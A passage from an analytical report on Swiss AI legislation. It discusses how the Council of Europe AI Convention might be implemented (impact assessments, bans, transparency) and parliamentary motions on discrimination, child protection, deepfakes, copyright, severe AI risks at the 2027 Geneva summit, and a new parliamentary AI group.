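Critics can also invoke the requirement of equal effectiveness. If software makes discrimination harder to prove, leaving the burden of proof unchanged protects job applicants less well when software assesses them than when a recruiter does. On this reading, the Convention could support making discrimination easier to prove in AI cases, even without a general equal-treatment act.

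### The choices that will decide how strong the law is

The fact sheets also show which decisions the drafters face. The most important is probably the one about impact assessments, in which an organisation examines a system's risks to fundamental rights before using it. The Convention requires a framework that includes repeated reviews, documentation and attention to the views of those affected. Swiss law already requires a data protection impact assessment when processing carries a high risk, but the Bundesamt für Justiz concluded that this isn't enough, because it does not apply to systems that use no personal data and, in the private sector, does not directly cover discrimination. Braun Binder and colleagues add that nobody has to repeat the assessment regularly, so a company may miss a bias that develops after the system is introduced.

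The law would be weak if it largely confined the new assessment to public bodies and let them do it once, rather than also covering private uses such as recruitment and requiring a new assessment when the system or its results change. AlgorithmWatch CH also wants public authorities to publish the results in a register. The drafters have to weigh these demands against a concern they share with business, that too heavy a procedure may put people off using it and that companies should not have to complete two similar assessments for the same software. A single form covering both data protection and discrimination would be an obvious compromise.

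If a company ignores these duties, the data protection commissioner can today order an assessment, threaten a fine of up to 250,000 francs for disobedience, and suspend or stop the data processing. But the commissioner must first hear of the case, and the law doesn't directly punish a company for skipping the assessment. Private companies also don't have to consult the commissioner about remaining high risks if they have asked their own data protection adviser, so such consultations are very rare. Under OFCOM's minimal variant, AI supervisors could only investigate, so they would have weaker powers over AI than the commissioner already has over personal data.

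AlgorithmWatch CH regards bans as a last resort, but would ban several uses it considers incompatible with a democratic society, including biometric identification in public places, most emotion recognition, some forms of predictive policing, and social scoring by public or private bodies. It would also ban the sale and export of such technology. The Bundesamt für Justiz replied that a ban for public authorities would be largely symbolic. The constitution already forbids them to restrict fundamental rights without a legal basis or to violate the core of a right, and parliament could repeal an ordinary statutory ban at any time. Alternatively, the law could allow certain uses only with parliament's express authorisation.

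That somewhat understates the value of a ban. With an explicit rule, a police force knows in advance what it may not buy, while a constitutional principle may help only after someone has gone to court. But the argument is awkward for the Federal Council, which wants its rules to affect mainly the state. The constitutional limits on restricting fundamental rights do not apply to companies, so a statutory ban would change the law most in the private sector.

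The drafters face a similar choice on transparency. AlgorithmWatch CH demands that people be told when a system has contributed to a decision about them, even if a human made the final decision, and that they receive reasons and enough information to challenge it. Public authorities must already give reasons for their rulings, so for them this mostly extends an existing duty. Companies have no general duty to explain why they rejected an applicant, so a new one would be a significant change and would cost them money. If the bill leaves out private decisions that involve a human, the two warehouse applicants will be no better informed than they are now.

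## What has parliament asked for?

Parliament has asked several times for stricter AI rules than the Federal Council wanted, but mostly to address particular harms. In 2025 and 2026, majorities in one or both chambers backed measures to protect authors and publishers, children, and people who appear in fake sexual images. Broader requests on discrimination and employees' rights came mainly from the Greens and the Social Democrats (SP) and seem to have made less progress.

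The Swiss parliament has two chambers, the National Council with 200 members and the Council of States with 46. A motion binds the Federal Council only if both chambers adopt it. A postulate is only a request for a report. Many of the AI motions date from 2024, before the Federal Council chose its approach, so their texts are not reactions to it. But the main votes came afterwards and show where members thought the government's plan was not enough.

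| Author of the motion | Subject | Federal Council | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balthasar Glättli, Greens (24.3796) | Impact assessments for the federal government's AI | Against | On the National Council's agenda, autumn 2025 |
| Petra Gössi, FDP (24.4596) | Protection of copyrighted works from AI | Has begun to implement it | Binding |
| Fabio Regazzi, Centre (24.4464) | Strategy against the abuse of images | Against | National Council amended it, 106 to 88, autumn 2025; back to the Council of States |
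| Andrea Gmür-Schönenberger, Centre (26.3242) | Protection of minors online | Against | Council of States adopted it, 31 to 11, summer 2026; on to the National Council |
| Linda De Ventura, SP | International agreement on severe AI risks | Against, but shares part of the aim | Filed in autumn 2026 |

### Discrimination and rights at work

Glättli filed two motions on automated decisions in 2024. The broader one, datenrecht.ch's *Motion Glättli (24.3795)*, would oblige the Federal Council to create or adapt laws against discrimination by fully or partly automated decisions. Glättli's examples were housing, insurance premiums, credit and job applications.

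The legal argument rests on two constitutional provisions. One prohibits discrimination, and the other requires the authorities to ensure that fundamental rights, where suitable, also apply between private parties. Glättli argued that no statute yet applies the general ban on discrimination between private parties. The second provision requires lawmakers to act but gives a rejected applicant no clear claim against a company, so the motion called for legislation. The legal opinion for the two federal commissions later found much the same gap.

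Glättli also argued that software makes discrimination worse because one system can affect many people. If fifty companies use the same biased scoring program, it can turn a person away from all of them, while a biased recruiter affects applicants to only one company. The motion raised the difficulty of proving discrimination and called for duties of transparency and care that increase with the risk, including impact assessments.

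In the motion, Glättli anticipated the reply that the government was already reviewing the law, and suggested building the protection into any legislation that came out of that review. The Federal Council can still do this, since non-discrimination is one of the subjects of the coming bill. In November 2025 the commissions were still calling on the Federal Council and parliament to commit to discrimination-free AI, according to EKR's *Algorithmische Diskriminierung*.

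In the second motion, Glättli asked for transparent, risk-based impact assessments of the federal government's own systems. The Nationalrat's *Ergänzung zur Tagesordnung* (2025), an agenda for that year's autumn session, records that the Federal Council recommended rejecting the motion and that Glättli disagreed. However, the AI Convention requires a framework for such assessments, and the bill also covers risk assessment, so the government may end up proposing part of what it opposed in the motion.

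A motion from the business-friendly FDP would speed up the state's use of AI. *Pilotprogramm KI-Assistenz in Asylverfahren* (2025) would give the migration and border authorities 12 months to start testing AI assistants in parts of the asylum intake. The party argued that software can take over routine tasks without replacing the legal examination, and that the Data Protection Act already requires an impact assessment for risky data processing.

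That argument is stronger for asylum files than for many other uses, because the files consist of personal data and the Act clearly applies. But officials would not have to repeat the assessment regularly once the pilot is running. Routine tasks can also affect the outcome. If an assistant's summary of an interview leaves out a threat the applicant described, the official deciding the case may never consider it.

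Min Li Marti (SP) responded to the February 2025 decision with an interpellation in March (25.3199). In its May answer, the Federal Council left open how far it would go in implementing the Convention. This is fair while officials are still drafting, but parliament has little to debate until the bill appears. Marti also filed a postulate on European cooperation in AI (25.3197), which the Swiss Parliament's *Eingereichte Vorstösse* (2025) lists among the session's new requests.

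Requests on employees' rights go back further, at least to 2020, when Barbara Gysi (SP) asked in a postulate (20.3569) for a report on how employees take part when their companies digitalise and how the law could improve this. The Federal Council opposed it, saying that employers and unions should settle such matters mainly through collective agreements. The National Council dropped the postulate in June 2022 because it had not dealt with it within two years, according to Année politique suisse's *Mitbestimmung und Mitarbeitendenrechte bei der Digitalisierung der Arbeitswelt*.

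Gysi then planned a motion to give employees more rights where companies use algorithmic systems, as Städeli (2023) reported in the newspaper *NZZ am Sonntag*. A researcher quoted in the article said that companies consult their staff in only 9 percent of cases before introducing an automated decision system. The researcher wanted workforces to have collective rights to demand an understandable explanation and to object if necessary.

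The figure weakens the Federal Council's reply to Gysi's postulate. If collective agreements worked well here, consultation would probably be much more common. They also do nothing for employees they don't cover. The union syndicom pointed out in its 2025 resolution that, according to the government's own legal analysis, there is a case for rights to information and participation at work. Yet participation at work is not among the five subjects OFCOM has named for the bill. Rules on transparency or risk assessment could include it, but the government has not said they will.

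Parliament has also been slow to deal with its own requests. In 2024, Estelle Revaz (SP) filed a postulate (24.4120) asking for an analysis of AI's effects on certain occupations. It was still on Parliament's agenda for the summer session of 2026.

### Children and fake images

Motions about children and fake images won majorities more easily, including among members of the Centre party. Regazzi proposed a strategy against the abuse of images, with special attention to children and young people. The Council of States approved the motion in spring 2025, and the National Council extended the text in the autumn. The strategy should now combine technical, legal, ethical and educational measures, prompt public and private bodies to take concrete steps, and follow the EU's approach to protecting minors.

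According to Swico, which also opposed the motion, Justice Minister Beat Jans replied that Switzerland already had enough legal instruments and that another strategy would not help. The result was close, and the committee that proposed the longer text had approved it by only 13 votes to 12. Jans's objection had some merit because a strategy gives victims no new rights, but existing law mainly helps victims after someone has made or spread an image, and the National Council also wanted prevention.

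Gmür-Schönenberger's motion would go further because it calls for legislation. Large platforms and search engines would have to check their products regularly for risks to minors and take protective measures. The law would ban personalised advertising aimed at minors and certain recommendation systems that rely on user profiles, and generative AI would need comparable safeguards. Swico's *Sessionsrückblick Sommersession 2026* (2026) reports that the Federal Council sympathised with the aim but opposed the motion because it was still evaluating the consultation on its separate law for online platforms and did not want to pre-empt the result.

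Swico agreed and added that parents, schools and companies share responsibility for protecting children. The procedural objection is reasonable, since the consultation had asked about this subject. Supporters, however, consider a motion useful at this stage because parliament can use it to tell the government what the final bill must contain. The Council of States adopted the motion by a large majority.

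In June 2026 the National Council called for a law requiring AI providers to stop their models from generating sexualised deepfakes at will, and for a body to check that they do, according to Netzwoche's *Nationalrat fordert Massnahmen gegen sexualisierte KI-Deepfakes* (2026). Netzwoche expected that the EU, which was further along, could ban such deepfakes as early as September.

This request departs from the principle, which economiesuisse defends, that the law should regulate what people do and not the technology. Existing law can punish a person who makes a fake nude picture of a classmate. The National Council wants providers to build their models so that people cannot use them to make such pictures. To enforce this, an authority would have to test models and order changes, which would require more than the purely investigative powers in OFCOM's minimal plan for supervision.

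### Copyright

Parliament has gone furthest on copyright, where it has given the government a binding order. Gössi, who represents Schwyz in the Council of States, wanted comprehensive protection for journalistic content and other copyrighted works when AI providers use them. Under her original 2024 motion, AI companies would have needed permission before using a work (opt-in), and some of the exceptions that allow use without permission would no longer have applied.

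Opt-in and opt-out differ largely in who has to act. If a company wants to train a model on a small newspaper's archive, under opt-in it must first ask the publisher, who can refuse or name a price. Under opt-out it may use the articles unless the publisher has objected, for example by using a file on its website to tell automated programs to stay away. Opt-out is much cheaper for developers, who need millions of texts. But a publisher who learns of the practice late may not object until the company has already trained the model on the archive.

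Swico's *Sessionsrückblick Frühjahrssession 2025* (2025) records that the Council of States adopted the original text without opposition in spring 2025, although Swico had recommended rejection. The National Council's committee for science, education and culture then held hearings and concluded that the text would harm research and business. It proposed a softer version by 18 votes to 6, with one abstention. Katja Christ of the Green Liberals told the chamber that the original would in effect have banned AI, and that no other country had such a strict rule. Jans asked members to also consider the interests of the digital economy and research.

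The National Council adopted the softer version by 121 votes to 66, deciding by almost two to one that the government should act. Swico presented the 66 opposing votes as evidence that there was no urgent need for legislation, but they show only that a sizeable minority shared that view.

Swico argued more convincingly that opt-in, as proposed in the original text, would have made it practically impossible to develop, train and sell large language models from Switzerland. A Swiss rule would apply most directly to developers in Switzerland, while a foreign company could still train its model abroad under the law there. Swiss authors might then gain little, and Swiss developers would bear most of the burden.

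Swico's claim that publishers can already protect themselves is weaker. Technical signals work only if the companies that collect texts respect them, and these signals can't remove an article from a model already trained on it. If parliament still saw a need for legislation, Swico insisted on an opt-out system and on exceptions that would not obstruct innovation.

Parliament has since sent the motion to the Federal Council, and Jans said in June 2026 that work on it had begun, according to an update to Netzwoche's *Parlament will KI-Anbieter in die Pflicht nehmen* (2025). By then AI had also made a second copyright project outdated. This was a bill (25.064), sent to parliament by the Federal Council in mid-2025, that would make large online services such as Google pay media companies for using their journalism, mainly the headlines, short extracts and small preview pictures that appear in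 search results.

The National Council sent the media copyright bill back to the government in March 2026, and the Council of States did the same in June with no opposing votes. Both chambers wanted the government to examine what media companies should receive when AI providers train models on their articles or when AI applications process them. Swissinfo's *Swiss parliament considers adding AI apps to media copyright bill* (2026) also gave AI as the reason for the review. Jans supported the decision because search engines increasingly use generative AI.

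A short extract may lead a reader to the newspaper's website, where the publisher can earn money from advertising or a subscription, but an AI-generated answer may tell the reader everything they wanted to know, so they never visit. If the bill covered only extracts, it could therefore be out of date soon after it took effect.

But combining the bill with Gössi's motion will probably delay payments to the media by about two years, according to Netzwoche. Swico also supported sending the bill back, although it rejects the proposed right altogether. It regards extracts as a way to direct readers to articles and prefers public subsidies for struggling media. The unanimous vote in the Council of States therefore does not show that everyone wants AI companies to pay.

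The Council of States also set limits. Its committee's spokesman, Matthias Michel of the FDP, asked the government to look at existing solutions abroad, to avoid a special Swiss burden if possible, and to keep the law technology-neutral. Business associations attach similar conditions to AI rules in general. Parliament has ordered the government to act on copyright but has not decided the main question of whether AI companies must ask permission or pay before they use a work.

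### Severe risks and the Geneva summit

The February 2025 decision was mainly about fundamental rights in Switzerland. In 2026 members of parliament also turned to severe risks from the most capable AI models. In this debate, severe risks usually means very large-scale harm, such as attacks on vital infrastructure or AI systems that nobody can control. A Swiss law for individual sectors could do little about a model developed in California or China, so the debate concerns foreign policy.

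Rösti set out the government's position in Geneva on 8 July 2026. He said international governance of AI is positive if it is "minimal", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026). *Schweiz setzt auf minimale internationale KI-Regulierung* (2026), a German-language news report, described this as support for international rules within as lean a framework as possible.

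On 12 August 2026 the Federal Council set out the broad outline of the June 2027 Geneva AI summit, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026). In early October, National Council members from all parliamentary groups appealed to the government to put global AI risks at the centre of the summit. They wanted Switzerland to take the lead and work actively towards minimum standards for the risks of the most capable models, Inside IT's *Parlamentarische Gruppe KI formiert sich* (2026) reported.

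*Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* (Schurter, 2026) presented the appeal as growing political pressure on a minister who wants weak regulation. The signatories included members of the parliamentary group of Rösti's own Swiss People's Party, which usually opposes new regulation. The appeal drew support from every group, but this does not show that most members of parliament support it, and it has no legal force.

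The two positions are also closer than they appear from the headline. A short list of safety standards for only the few most powerful models would be minimal in scope and still meet much of the appeal. Rösti and the signatories disagree more about what the host should try to achieve. He stressed the danger of too many rules, while they feared that the summit would do too little about the risks.

In the autumn session, Linda De Ventura, an SP member from Schaffhausen, and 14 co-signatories filed a motion that would oblige the Federal Council to use the summit to start a process towards an international agreement on severe risks from especially capable AI. They want the agreement to be as ambitious as possible and binding under international law. In November the Federal Council opposed the motion but shared part of its aim, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel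 ab* (2026).

The existing AI Convention would not make such an agreement redundant, because it excludes national defence and most research and development. A developer might discover a dangerous ability while still testing a model internally, so an agreement on severe risks would probably have to cover that stage.

The main argument against the motion is that if the host announces a binding treaty as its goal, it may put off governments that would accept common tests or voluntary standards. Supporters can answer that De Ventura asks only for the start of a process, and that a Swiss chair has already led the negotiations on one binding AI treaty. By adopting the motion, parliament can oblige the Federal Council to try, but it has no power to make other countries take part. The motion could affect the summit only if both chambers agreed to it before June 2027.

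### A new parliamentary group with industry backing

Shortly after the appeal, just under 30 of the 246 members of parliament announced a parliamentary group on artificial intelligence. The group includes members from different parties and language regions, and its president is Dominik Blunschy, a Centre member of the National Council from Schwyz. Inside IT reported that they timed the launch for the coming consultation and the summit. Blunschy said that parliament must understand how the technology works before it decides on its rules. He wants good conditions for innovation and clear limits where they are necessary.

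The group planned its first event for the winter session of 2026, then two events a year during sessions, as well as visits to companies and institutions. Members want to see practical uses of AI and discuss them with experts from business, research and society. Such groups are informal and have no power to decide on bills, which their members vote on in parliament. Many members will have to vote on technical questions, such as what an impact assessment should contain, without having worked on AI before.

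The group's two supporters are Salesforce and SwissAI, an association of AI users. Salesforce's head has called for liability rules, so the company does not oppose all regulation. But it will have to follow any rules parliament passes, and supporting the group gives it regular contact with the members of parliament who care most about AI.

This is more concrete than the general accusation of lobbying that Angela Müller of AlgorithmWatch CH made in June 2026. But it does not support her claim that lobbying slowed the law down, because the group started work long after the February 2025 decision. Whether the backing gives industry an advantage depends largely on whom the group invites. If members hear from a company that sells recruitment software, they should also hear from someone who has tested such software for discrimination.
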